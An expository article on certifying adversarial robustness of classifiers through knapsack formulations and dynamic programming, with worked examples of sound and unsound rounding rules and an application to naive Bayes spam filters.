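# Dynamic programming and knapsack methods for certifying adversarial robustness

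## What is a certified lower bound on robustness, and what is a knapsack problem?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers give the wrong answer after a small, deliberate change to the input. Robustness certification tries to prove that an attacker cannot alter the classifier's answer for a given input by changing that input within a set limit.

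For some classifiers, finding the most damaging change is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Computer scientists have long solved such problems by dynamic programming, which tabulates the answers to small versions of a problem and builds the full answer from them. The same kind of table yields proofs of robustness if rounding is handled carefully.

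The worry is a little over a decade old. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces its systematic study to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem over small changes to the input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

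### Perturbations, budgets and margins

Let $x$ be an input with correct class $y$, and suppose the classifier gets it right. A change $\delta$ is an adversarial perturbation if the classifier gets $x+\delta$ wrong. With no limit on $\delta$ the idea is empty, because an attacker could simply swap one picture for another. Every robustness statement therefore needs a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the most change the attacker may make, and a way of measuring change. The usual measures are the ℓp norms,

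$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$ (one pixel value, say, or one blood measurement). Take $\delta = (3, -4, 0)$. Its ℓ1 norm is 7, the sum of the absolute changes. Its ℓ2 norm is 5, the ordinary Euclidean length, and its ℓ∞ norm is 4, the largest single change. The ℓ0 "norm", which is not strictly a norm, counts the changed features: here 2.

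These measures describe different attackers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that ℓ0 suits an attacker who can change only a few features, and that a model robust in ℓ∞ may still be fooled by invisible changes under another norm. For small colour images, a common choice is ℓ∞ with a budget of 2/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to two of its 255 brightness steps.

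A classifier usually computes a score for each class and answers with the highest. Write $z_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$. The margin over a rival class $k$ is $m_k(x) = z_y(x) - z_k(x)$, and the prediction holds while the margins over all rivals are positive. Verification then becomes a minimisation problem, which De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, states for the ℓ∞ case:

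$$m_k^{*} = \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} m_k(x+\delta).$$

The input is robust at budget $\epsilon$ if this worst-case margin is positive for every rival, and an adversarial perturbation exists if the margin is negative for any rival.

Robust here means that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues observe that a model that is confidently wrong at $x$ can have a valid certificate that it stays confidently wrong everywhere around $x$. Test results therefore count an input as a success only when the classifier labels it correctly and the proof succeeds.

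### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

For most models of interest nobody can compute the minimum quickly, so researchers close in on it from two sides. An attack is a search for a damaging $\delta$. Whatever it finds, the margin at that point is at least as large as the minimum, so an attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case margin. A certificate supplies a number $L_k$ and a proof that the minimum is no smaller. Together,

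$$L_k \;\le\; m_k^{*} \;\le\; m_k(x+\delta_{\text{attack}}).$$

The input is fragile if the number on the right is negative, and robust if $L_k$ is positive for every rival. A positive number on the right alone does not show which is true. Wang and colleagues stress that an adversarial example may exist even if an attack fails to find one, and several published defences looked strong only until someone wrote a better attack.

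The same ordering holds for a whole test set. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and that stronger attacks lower it. The share of inputs with a certificate is a lower bound. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, report both bounds for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The upper bound was 48%. Their more computationally demanding verifier certified 22% of the inputs alone, and running a less demanding one first raised the total to 36%, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 36% and 48%.

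The interval can be far wider. De Palma compared two networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. One, trained on attacked images, kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The other, trained partly on the kind of bounds that verifiers compute, kept 70.71% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified 64.4%. The verifier would have decided every image given unlimited time, but it had at most 600 seconds for each, so the 1.2% may reflect a fragile network, a proof method that ran out of time, or some of both.

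A single adversarial example inside the stated budget refutes a certificate. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, note that one example cannot refute a reported accuracy under attack, because that figure already allows for individual failures.

A verification method is sound if every input it certifies as robust is robust. It is complete if it also certifies every robust input. Soundness follows from the inequality above, because if a lower bound on the minimum is positive, the minimum must be positive too. A sound but incomplete method makes only false alarms, where it fails to certify a robust input.

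Maleki and Adibi used two relaxations to bound the margin of one image of an 8 over the class 2. A relaxation is a simplified problem that allows the attacker everything the true problem allows and somewhat more. The looser relaxation gave a lower bound of −0.0355, which did not certify the image. Adding constraints raised the bound to 0.1793 for the same image and network, and this certified the image against that class. (Their formulas use the opposite sign.) Branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one, can continue this tightening to completeness, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes, but the number of cases can become very large.

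Papers in this area often report verified error, which is the share of test inputs that a method does not certify. These are inputs that the classifier gets wrong, inputs whose prediction an allowed perturbation can change, and robust inputs that the method fails to prove robust. De Palma's two networks had verified errors of 98.8% and 35.6%. Papers also often report the certified radius of an input, which is the largest perturbation budget for which the method proves that the prediction cannot change.

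Some models allow a radius to be certified without any search. Suppose a change of ℓ2 length $r$ in the input never moves the vector of scores by more than $L \cdot r$. The central theorem in *Lipschitz Thinking* then certifies a radius equal to the smallest margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$. With a margin of 3 and $L = 1$, the radius is about 2.12. A certified radius is also a lower bound, on the distance to the nearest wrong answer, which may be much larger.

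### Three knapsacks and a table

A knapsack problem has a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and a bag that can hold only a limited total weight. The task is to pack the highest total value without exceeding that limit. In the 0-1 knapsack problem, each item is either packed whole or left out.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 2 |
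| C | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The best packing is B with C, worth 10. The obvious rule, which is to start with the item that has the most value per unit of weight, gives only 9, because it picks A and leaves one unit of room, too little for any other item.

In the fractional knapsack problem, the packer may take parts of items, and it is optimal to take the items with the highest value per unit weight first. Here that means all of A and a third of B, worth 9 + 2 = 11. Every packing of whole items is also a legal fractional packing, so the fractional optimum is an upper bound on the 0-1 optimum, and it is quick to compute.

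The multiple-choice knapsack problem puts the items in groups and requires exactly one option from each group, with "nothing" usually among the options. Suppose A also comes in a small version with weight 1 and value 3. Both versions together would fit the bag and be worth 12, but they belong to the same group, so only one can be packed and the best packing is still worth 10.

Dynamic programming finds that 10 without trying every subset. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, set out the textbook version. Write $T_j(c)$ for the best total value that the first $j$ items can give in a bag of capacity $c$, and let item $j$ have weight $a_j$ and value $b_j$. With no items there is no value, so $T_0(c)=0$. An item heavier than $c$ changes nothing, so in that case $T_j(c)=T_{j-1}(c)$. Otherwise

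$$T_j(c) = \max\big(\,b_j + T_{j-1}(c-a_j),\;\; T_{j-1}(c)\,\big),$$

which compares putting the item in, and filling the remaining room as well as possible, with leaving it out. For the example the table reads:

| Items available | c = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

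The answer is in the bottom right corner and is the larger of two totals. Leaving C out gives 9, the entry directly above. Including C uses 2 units and leaves 3. The row above has a 6 for 3 units, and adding C's value of 4 gives 10.

### Why the table is fast and the problem is still hard

Bringmann, Dürr and Polak (2024), in *Even Faster Knapsack via Rectangular Monotone Min-Plus Convolution and Balancing*, credit Richard Bellman with the table method, which takes about $n \cdot t$ steps for $n$ items and capacity $t$. Yet knapsack is also on Richard Karp's original list of 21 NP-complete problems. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if its own solutions can also be checked quickly. Here "fast" and "quickly" mean that the running time grows only as a polynomial in the length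 of the input. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists.

The two facts are compatible because a number's value grows exponentially with its number of digits. A capacity of 1,000,000 has only seven digits but requires a table with a million columns, and adding an eighth digit multiplies the number of columns by ten. Computer scientists call such a running time pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is polynomial in the capacity's numerical value and therefore exponential in its number of digits.

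In certification, most of the digits are decimal places, because distances between inputs are rarely whole numbers. Calzavara and colleagues multiply the distances by a power of ten before building the table, so each extra decimal place makes the table ten times wider. Rounding to fewer places reduces the computation. If the rounding always favours the attacker, the method stays sound, but it occasionally fails to certify an input that is robust.

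Until recently, researchers had good reason to think the table was close to the fastest possible method when the capacity is about as large as the number of items. A much faster algorithm would have contradicted the min-plus convolution hypothesis, a standard assumption about how quickly a computer can combine two lists of numbers. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted that hypothesis, and its result leads to knapsack algorithms that run in less than quadratic time in this case. Their running times still depend on the numerical value of the capacity, so they don't change the fact that knapsack is NP-hard.

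### The attacker's knapsack

Each feature is an item. Its weight is the change needed for that feature to lower the margin, its value is the resulting loss of margin, and the knapsack's capacity is the perturbation budget. The attacker chooses the set of features with the highest total value that fits within the budget, and the worst-case margin is the original margin minus that total.

The three items above can be treated as features under an ℓ1 budget of 5, so that each packing is an attack. If the original margin is 10.5, changing A alone lowers it to 1.5. The best attack, changing B and C, lowers it to 0.5, so the input is robust. The fractional answer of 11 gives a certified lower bound of −0.5, which fails to certify the input even though it is robust. If the original margin is 9.5, changing A still fails, leaving a margin of 0.5, but changing B and C together flips the prediction.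 Many textbook approximations to knapsack return a good packing, but a packing is only an attack, however close to optimal it is. A certificate needs an upper bound on what any packing could achieve.

The norm determines the weight of each change. Under ℓ1, a change of 4 weighs 4 and the capacity is $\epsilon$. Under ℓ2, the same change weighs 16 and the capacity is $\epsilon^2$, because the squared ℓ2 norm is the sum of the squared changes. Under ℓ0, every changed feature weighs 1, so the attacker sorts the features by how much changing each one reduces the margin and takes those with the largest reductions until the capacity is full. Under ℓ∞, there is no shared capacity, because each feature can change by up to $\epsilon$ regardless of the others.

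The attacker's problem matches a knapsack problem exactly only when the score is separable, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on a different feature or group of features. Otherwise, how much changing one feature lowers the score depends on what the attacker does to the others, so the knapsack items no longer have fixed values.

Most features also offer the attacker more than one useful change, so the multiple-choice knapsack is the natural form. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision tree whose score the attacker wants to raise from 0.2. Adding 1 to one feature sends the input to a leaf with score 0.3, and adding 5 to another sends it to a leaf with score 0.8. The attacker can choose only one of these options, because an input ends in a single leaf of each tree. The second raises the score more but uses more of the budget, so the better choice depends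 on what the attacker could achieve in the model's other trees with the budget that remains.

Researchers in this field also budget quantities other than input change. Some neural network verifiers replace the network's curved functions with straight pieces, and solving a knapsack problem can determine how to divide a limited number of pieces among those functions. In randomised smoothing, which replaces a model with its average output over random changes to the input, the limited quantity is probability mass. The proof assumes that the model's correct answers fall where shifting the input reduces their probability the most. Because probability mass can be divided into any amounts, this knapsack problem is fractional.

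## How does dynamic programming over a discretised perturbation budget give a sound bound?

A verifier must divide the perturbation budget into steps and round each of the attacker's real-valued changes to a whole number of steps before it can use the knapsack table. Some ways of rounding give a valid lower bound on the worst-case margin, but others lead the verifier to certify inputs that an attacker can break.

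A small example is enough to show the difference. Suppose a model's margin over a rival class is a separable score,

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j(x_j),$$

with $d = 3$ features. Each term contributes 2 at the original input, so the clean margin is 6. Each term drops once its feature has moved far enough:

| Feature | Smallest change that lowers its term | Term before | Term after | Loss of margin |
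|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 1.0. Changing all three features requires 1.10, which exceeds the budget. The most damaging pair, features 1 and 2, requires 0.80 in total and lowers the margin to 0.5, so the input is robust, but only narrowly.

Two quick bounds fail to certify it. In the cruder one, every feature can use the whole budget at once, so all three terms drop and the bound is 6 − 7.5 = −1.5. This is the exact answer for an ℓ∞ attacker with the same budget. Wang and colleagues note that the ℓ∞ worst case is never better for the defender than the ℓp worst case at equal $\epsilon$, so the bound is valid, though loose.

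The fractional knapsack gives a somewhat better bound. Feature 2 gives the most loss per unit of change (about 7.14), and features 1 and 3 tie at about 6.67. Taking features 2 and 1 whole leaves 0.20 of the budget, which covers two thirds of the change to feature 3 and so adds two thirds of its loss, or 1.33. The total loss is 6.83 and the bound is about −0.83. The relaxation makes the loss from each feature proportional to the change, but in the real model two thirds of the change to feature 3 has no effect.

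When each feature offers one such drop, the fractional bound is below the true value by less than the loss of the one feature it splits. This error is small for a model with hundreds of features that each matter a little, but here it is larger than the whole margin, and the method has no setting that would tighten the bound.

### The recursion with an exact budget

Dynamic programming starts from what the attacker can do to one term alone. Let

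$$C(\delta, j) = \min_{|t| \le \delta} g_j(x_j + t)$$

be the lowest value of term $j$ when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ in either direction. In the example, $C(\delta, 1)$ is 2 while $\delta$ is below 0.45 and −1 from there on. A term with many thresholds gives a staircase with more drops, which is how the method handles a feature that offers the attacker several options. $C$ never rises as $\delta$ grows, because a larger allowance still permits every smaller move.

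Now let $D(\epsilon, j)$ be the lowest possible sum of the first $j$ terms when the changes to those $j$ features total at most $\epsilon$. For one feature, $D(\epsilon, 1) = C(\epsilon, 1)$. After that,

$$D(\epsilon, j+1) = \min_{0 \le \delta \le \epsilon} \big[\, D(\epsilon - \delta, j) + C(\delta, j+1) \,\big].$$

Any attack on the first $j+1$ features uses some amount $\delta$ of the budget on feature $j+1$ and leaves $\epsilon - \delta$ for the others. If the score is separable, then once that split is fixed, changing feature $j+1$ doesn't affect the other terms, so the attacker can minimise the two parts separately. The recursion then tries every split.

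For the third feature in the example, only two splits of the budget matter. Giving it nothing leaves 1.0 for features 1 and 2, which is enough to change both, so the sum is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. Giving it 0.30 lowers its term to 0 and leaves 0.70, which is enough to change either of the other features but not both. Changing feature 1 gives the lower sum, 1 + 0 = 1. The minimum over the two splits is 0.5, as before.

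The difficulty is that $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are real numbers. For this model the exact function $D(\epsilon, 3)$ is a staircase with eight levels:

| Budget from | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

There is one level for each of the eight subsets of three features. Each new feature can double the number of levels, so twenty features can produce more than a million. Wang and colleagues observe that the exact recursion therefore takes exponential time, and they restrict the budget to a grid instead.

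### What adds up under norms other than ℓ1

The recursion above subtracts $\delta$ from $\epsilon$, which is correct for ℓ1. For any other finite $p$, the budget limits the sum of the p-th powers of the changes, such as the sum of squares for ℓ2. The recursion stays the same except that the total budget becomes $\epsilon^p$ and $C(s, j)$ becomes the lowest value of term $j$ when $|\delta_j|^p \le s$.

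The guarantee can fail if the table adds plain changes instead of their powers. If the attacker in the example has an ℓ2 budget of 0.65, the capacity is 0.65² = 0.4225. Changing all three features uses 0.2025 + 0.1225 + 0.09 = 0.415, so the attack fits and the margin falls to −1.5. A table that added plain changes up to 0.65 would allow changes to features 2 and 3 at most. It would give a worst-case margin of 1.5 and certify a vulnerable input.

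Wang and colleagues write their recursion in the ℓ1 form, which adds the sizes of the changes without raising them to a power, and their main verification experiments use ℓ1. In their proof that the exact problem is hard, they add p-th powers instead. They turn a knapsack item of weight $w$ into a feature whose threshold is $w^{1/p}$ away, so crossing the threshold uses exactly $w$ of the budget.

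Raising changes to a power also affects how much of a grid step they fill. With squared changes and a step of 0.01, a change of 0.1 fills one step, but a change of 0.05 fills only a quarter of a step. Squaring shrinks small changes proportionally much more than large ones, so a grid that is fine enough for large changes may count small ones as using none of the budget.

### One free step for every feature

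Let $\nu$ be the grid step, and let $P$ be the smallest whole number with $P\nu \ge \epsilon$ (or $P\nu \ge \epsilon^p$ for other norms). The obvious discretisation, which splits $a$ steps by giving $b$ whole steps to the new feature and $a - b$ to the earlier ones, is unsound because it considers only attackers who use whole steps. With a step of 0.25, for example, it counts a change of 0.30 as 0.50.

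The failure appears if we raise the budget in the example to 1.1, which is exactly enough for all three changes and makes the true worst case −1.5. With $\nu = 0.25$, the budget rounds up to five steps and each change rounds up to two, so the table allows only two of the three changes. It returns 0.5, and the input is wrongly certified. This happens because rounding up adds only 0.15 to the budget but adds 0.40 to the amount the three changes need.

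Wang and colleagues repair this with an extra step in the recursion:

$$\tilde D(a\nu, j+1) = \min_{b \in \{1, \dots, a\}} \big[\, \tilde D((a-b+1)\nu, j) + C(b\nu, j+1) \,\big],$$

starting from $\tilde D(a\nu, 1) = C(a\nu, 1)$. The certified lower bound is $\tilde D(P\nu, d)$.

The new feature receives $b$ steps, but the budget for the others falls by only $b - 1$. In effect, every feature gets one step that doesn't count against the budget, and the attacker distributes $P - 1$ additional steps among them.

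Here is the whole table for the example at $\nu = 0.25$. Lowering any one of the three terms takes two steps.

| Features included | Budget 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 2 | 4 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The bottom right entry compares four splits. Giving feature 3 one step leaves the full budget of 1.00 for the others, and the sum is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. Giving it two steps leaves 0.75, where the entry in the row above is still −1.5, and feature 3's term drops to 0, so the sum is −1.5. Giving it three or four steps only leaves less for the others. The bound at the full budget is therefore −1.5, no better than if every feature could use the full budget. The grid is too coarse, because the free steps are large enough to cover the 0.10 that the attacker lacks.

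In the extreme case, a single step is as large as the whole budget. Then $P = 1$, no steps count against the budget, and every feature can move by up to $\epsilon$, so the table reproduces the crude bound exactly. When the budget is a whole number of steps, the bound is never worse than the crude bound, because no feature receives more than $P$ steps.

The features can enter the table in any order, because the result is a minimum over all ways of distributing the budget steps among them. Wang and colleagues use this when they train robust models made of decision stumps, which are trees that compare one feature with one threshold. To evaluate a new stump, they fill the table for all the features except the one it tests, and add that feature last. They compute one bound for attacks that leave the input to the left of the new threshold and another for attacks that put it to the right. The smaller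 bound is a simple function of the stump's output values, so they can choose those values to improve the certified margin directly.

### Why the extra step makes the bound sound

The claim to prove is slightly more general than the one needed: for every $a \ge 1$, every $j$, and every real budget $s \le a\nu$,

$$\tilde D(a\nu, j) \le D(s, j).$$

The proof is by induction on the number of features. For one feature, $\tilde D(a\nu, 1) = C(a\nu, 1)$. Since $C$ does not increase as its allowance grows and $s \le a\nu$, this is at most $C(s, 1) = D(s, 1)$.

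Suppose the claim holds for the first $j$ features, and take any attack on the first $j+1$ features whose changes total at most $s$. Let $\delta$ be its change to feature $j+1$, and let $b$ be the smallest positive integer with $b\nu \ge \delta$. Because $\delta \le s \le a\nu$, $b$ is at most $a$, so it is one of the recursion's candidates.

The allowance $b\nu$ covers the attack's change to feature $j+1$, so $C(b\nu, j+1)$ is no greater than the value the attack achieves on that term. For the other features, note that $b - 1$ steps were not enough to exceed $\delta$, which means $(b-1)\nu \le \delta$. What the attack spends on the first $j$ features is therefore at most

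$$s - \delta \;\le\; a\nu - (b-1)\nu \;=\; (a - b + 1)\nu.$$

The recursion passes down this budget, $(a-b+1)\nu$. The "+1" is needed because the inequality could fail with only $(a-b)\nu$, as it did in the example with a budget of 1.1. By the induction hypothesis, $\tilde D((a-b+1)\nu, j)$ is no greater than the sum the attack achieves on the first $j$ terms.

Adding the two parts shows that one candidate in the recursion's minimum is at most the attack's total, so the minimum is too. Since the attack was arbitrary, the claim holds for $j+1$ features. Setting $a = P$ and $s = \epsilon$ gives $\tilde D(P\nu, d) \le D(\epsilon, d)$.

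The bound remains sound if $C$ is replaced by any function that never increases with the allowance and never exceeds $C$. A verifier that cannot compute the worst case of a term exactly can therefore use such a lower bound instead.

### How far the bound can fall below the truth

The free steps also limit how pessimistic the result can be. Unrolling the recursion gives

$$\tilde D(P\nu, d) = \min \sum_{j=1}^{d} C(b_j\nu, j) \quad \text{over whole numbers } b_j \ge 1 \text{ with } \sum_j b_j = P + d - 1.$$

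Take the allocation that achieves this minimum. Each $C(b_j\nu, j)$ is a value that some real change of size at most $b_j\nu$ produces. Making all of those changes together is a real attack with an ℓ1 norm of at most $(P+d-1)\nu$. It may be over the original budget, but it is within the larger one. So the computed bound lies between two true worst cases:

$$D(\epsilon, d) \;\ge\; \tilde D(P\nu, d) \;\ge\; D\big((P+d-1)\nu,\, d\big).$$

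In other words, the method never reports a margin worse than an attacker with a somewhat larger budget could really achieve. In the example the larger budget is $1.0 + 2\nu$ whenever $\nu$ divides 1.0 evenly:

- At $\nu = 0.25$ it is 1.50, well above the 1.10 that all three changes cost, so the bracket runs from −1.5 to 0.5. The table gives −1.5.
- At $\nu = 0.05$ it is exactly 1.10. The three changes need 9, 7 and 6 steps, and with one free step each they use 8 + 6 + 5 = 19 paid steps. The attacker has 19. The bound is still −1.5.
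- At $\nu = 0.04$ it is 1.08. Both ends of the bracket are now 0.5, so the table must return 0.5, and the input is certified.

The jump from −1.5 to 0.5 is typical of models built from thresholds, because the method bounds the error in the budget, and a tiny overrun of the budget can let an attack push one more feature across its threshold. For smooth terms, the error in the margin is at most proportional to the error in the budget. If no term changes by more than $L$ per unit of its feature, an attack that exceeds an ℓ1 budget by $\eta$ can be scaled back to fit, which reduces its damage by at most $L\eta$. Since $(P+d-1)\nu$ exceeds $\epsilon$ by less than $d\nu$, the bound is then within $L d\nu$ of the true worst case.

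The $d$ in the bracket is large for images, but it is usually far too pessimistic. We can replace it with the number of features that can affect the score, because a free step matters only on a feature that the attack changes, and a feature whose term is constant drops out of the recursion.

Wang and colleagues verified classifiers with 20 stumps on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each stump tests one pixel, so at most 20 pixels mattered. They used an ℓ1 budget of 0.3 and a step of 0.005, which makes $P = 60$. With $d = 20$, the larger budget in the bracket is 0.395. With $d = 784$ it would be 4.215, fourteen times the actual budget, and the guarantee would be worthless.

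### Reading a certified radius from the table

The last row of the table holds a bound for every multiple of $\nu$ up to the full budget. These bounds never increase as the budget grows, so the certified radius is the largest $a\nu$ whose entry is positive. For other finite norms, it is the p-th root of that number. A verifier that only returns yes or no for a given budget would need repeated runs to find the radius.

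In the table for $\nu = 0.25$, the last row is 6, 3, 0.5, −1.5, so the certified radius is 0.75. The prediction actually changes at 1.10. With $\nu = 0.05$, the certified radius rises to 0.95. With $\nu = 0.04$, it is 1.04 if the table extends past the original budget of 1.0.

Let $r$ be the true ℓ1 distance at which the margin first stops being positive. The bracket implies that the entry for $a$ steps is positive whenever $(a+d-1)\nu$ is below $r$, so the certified radius falls short of $r$ by at most $d\nu$. At $\nu = 0.05$ the shortfall is 0.15, equal to this limit. At $\nu = 0.25$ the shortfall is 0.35 and the limit is 0.75.

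### Rounding costs down and the budget up

Calzavara and colleagues reach a sound bound by a different route. They keep the ordinary knapsack recursion and change the numbers that go into it. Their items are the leaves of decision trees, at most one from each tree. A leaf's weight is the p-th power of the smallest perturbation that sends the input there, and its value is the damage to the score. If $M_i(q)$ is the most damage the attacker can do to the first $i$ trees with $q$ steps, then

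$$M_i(q) = \max\Big( M_{i-1}(q),\;\; \max_{\text{leaves with } w \le q} \big[\, v + M_{i-1}(q - w) \,\big] \Big),$$

where $w$ and $v$ are the weight and value of a leaf of tree $i$, and $M_0(q) = 0$.

When the weights are not whole numbers of steps, the rule is to round each one down and the total budget up. The proof takes one line. If an attack has costs $c_j$ that add up to at most $\epsilon$, then

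$$\sum_j \Big\lfloor \frac{c_j}{\nu} \Big\rfloor \;\le\; \sum_j \frac{c_j}{\nu} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{\nu} \;\le\; \Big\lceil \frac{\epsilon}{\nu} \Big\rceil,$$

so the attack still fits after rounding, and the table cannot miss it. (The half-brackets mean rounding down on the left and up on the right.) Some attacks that are slightly too expensive will fit as well, and those cause the false alarms.

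The two rules are closely related, since both can be read as a knapsack in which each change uses a whole number of the attacker's steps. The next table shows, for each rule, how many steps are needed to change all three features of the example and how many steps the attacker has. If the attacker has enough steps, the bound is −1.5. Otherwise it is 0.5, the correct answer.

| Step ν | "+1" rule: charged / available | Bound | Round-down rule: charged / available | Bound |
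|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1+1+1 = 3 / 3 | −1.5 | 1+1+1 = 3 / 4 | −1.5 |
| 0.05 | 8+6+5 = 19 / 19 | −1.5 | 9+7+6 = 22 / 20 | 0.5 |
| 0.044 | 10+7+6 = 23 / 22 | 0.5 | 10+7+6 = 23 / 23 | −1.5 |
| 0.04 | 11+8+7 = 26 / 24 | 0.5 | 11+8+7 = 26 / 25 | 0.5 |

At $\nu = 0.05$ all three costs and the budget are whole numbers of steps, so rounding down changes nothing and the knapsack table is exact. The "+1" rule still allows an extra step on each feature, which is enough to lose the certificate.

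At $\nu = 0.044$ none of the costs is a whole number of steps. Both rules therefore round each cost down to the same number of steps, but the "+1" rule gives the attacker a budget one step smaller, and only the "+1" rule certifies the input. Both bounds are always valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the larger.

The 0.044 row also shows that a finer grid can give a looser bound, since the round-down rule fails there but succeeds at 0.05. This cannot happen if each coarse step is divided into a whole number of equal finer steps, because every attack that fits the budget on the finer grid then also fits it on the coarser one. Calzavara and colleagues refine the grid by adding decimal places, each of which divides every step into ten, so extra precision never loosens their bound.

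Rounding the budget up can loosen the bound unnecessarily. Rounding it down is also sound, because the rounded costs are whole numbers, so if their sum is at most $\epsilon/\nu$, it is also at most $\epsilon/\nu$ rounded down. At $\nu = 0.044$ the budget is 22.7 steps, which rounds down to 22. The attacker then can't make all three changes, which take 23 steps, and the bound becomes 0.5.

### Where rounding goes wrong

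Rounding to the nearest step is not sound, although it has a smaller average error than either safe rule. In the same example with a budget of 1.1, an attacker can change all three features and flip the prediction. With $\nu = 0.5$, the three changes need 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 steps, each of which rounds to 1, while the budget of 2.2 steps rounds to 2. The table therefore allows only two changes and gives a worst-case margin of 0.5, so the method certifies an input that is not robust.

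Rounding up only the budget would have made the bound sound in this case, but it doesn't in general. Suppose a hundred features each cost 0.6 of a step to change and the budget is 60 steps. The attacker can change all hundred, but a table that rounds costs to the nearest step allows only 60 changes. The rounding errors in the costs add up across all the features the attacker changes, while rounding up the budget adds less than one step. Rounding each cost down avoids the problem because the table then never overstates the cost of an attack.

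A subtler danger is an attack that uses the budget exactly. Wang and colleagues define $C(\delta, j)$ for changes smaller than $\delta$ when they introduce the recursion, but for changes of at most $\delta$ in the version for training. The difference matters when $\epsilon$ is a whole number of steps. Suppose the budget is 1.0 and changing a single feature by exactly 1.0 flips the prediction. If $P\nu = 1.0$ and $C$ covers only changes smaller than $P\nu$, the table misses the attack.

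The strict definition is safe if $P$ is the smallest whole number with $P\nu$ strictly greater than $\epsilon$, which is how the same paper first defines it. The induction then works with strict inequalities in the same places. This version also gives a tighter bound on the example. At $\nu = 0.05$ it sets $P = 21$, which leaves a budget of 20 steps, and it counts the three changes in full, as 9 + 7 + 6 = 22 steps. The bound is 0.5, where the version with "at most" gave −1.5. Using strict inequalities throughout makes the "+1" rule identical to rounding both the costs and the budget down.

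In the trees that Calzavara and colleagues use, an input goes right only if its feature is strictly above the threshold, so moving the feature exactly onto the threshold isn't enough. They therefore set the cost to the smallest floating-point number greater than the gap between the feature and the threshold.

Computer arithmetic also introduces rounding errors. In standard double precision, 0.3 divided by 0.1 comes out slightly below 3, and rounding that down gives 2 steps instead of 3. This error favours the attacker, so it can cause a false alarm but not a false certificate. An error that pushed a quotient up past the next whole step could cause a false certificate. To be sound on a real machine, an implementation must therefore control the direction of every rounding, including those the hardware makes.

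## Which models does the method fit directly, and how tight and fast is it on them?

The knapsack table adds up losses computed one feature at a time, so the score must be separable. Naive Bayes classifiers, once the standard spam filters, have such a score. Researchers used dynamic programming to attack these classifiers sixteen years before Wang and colleagues used it to certify a model.

### Spam filters, with the gain on a grid

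A naive Bayes filter treats the features of a message as independent within each class. The log-odds that the message is spam (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of spam to the probability of legitimate mail) are then a constant plus one term per feature. The filter blocks the message if this sum exceeds a threshold. To get a blocked message through, a spammer has to lower the sum by at least the amount by which it exceeds the threshold.

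Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, looked for the cheapest way to close it. Changing feature $i$ to the value $v$ costs the spammer $W_i(v)$ and lowers the log-odds by $g_i(v)$. This turns the knapsack round, because the spammer now minimises the cost of reaching a required gain. They therefore discretised the log-odds and left the costs alone. With gains counted in whole steps, let $A_i(w)$ be the lowest cost of gaining at least $w$ steps by changing the first $i$ features. Then

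$$A_i(w) = \min_{v} \big[\, W_i(v) + A_{i-1}(w - g_i(v)) \,\big],$$

where $v$ ranges over the values that do not raise the log-odds, including the current one, which costs nothing. If $w \le 0$ the cost is zero, and if $w > 0$ with no features left it is infinite. The running time is at most proportional to the gap in steps times the total number of feature values.

The result is an attack, and the paper does not specify whether to round up or down. To produce a certificate, the method would have to round every gain up and the gap down. Every real attack would then still reach the rounded target, so the lowest cost in the table could not exceed the true lowest cost.

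Dalvi and colleagues tested several kinds of spammer. One could add up to 20 words, so it was enough to sort the words by how strongly they count as evidence of legitimate mail and add the top ones. Another could add up to 200 letters, so a short word with a moderate effect could be a better choice than a long one with a large effect. Computing the first attack took less than 5 milliseconds per message, and the second took about 500.

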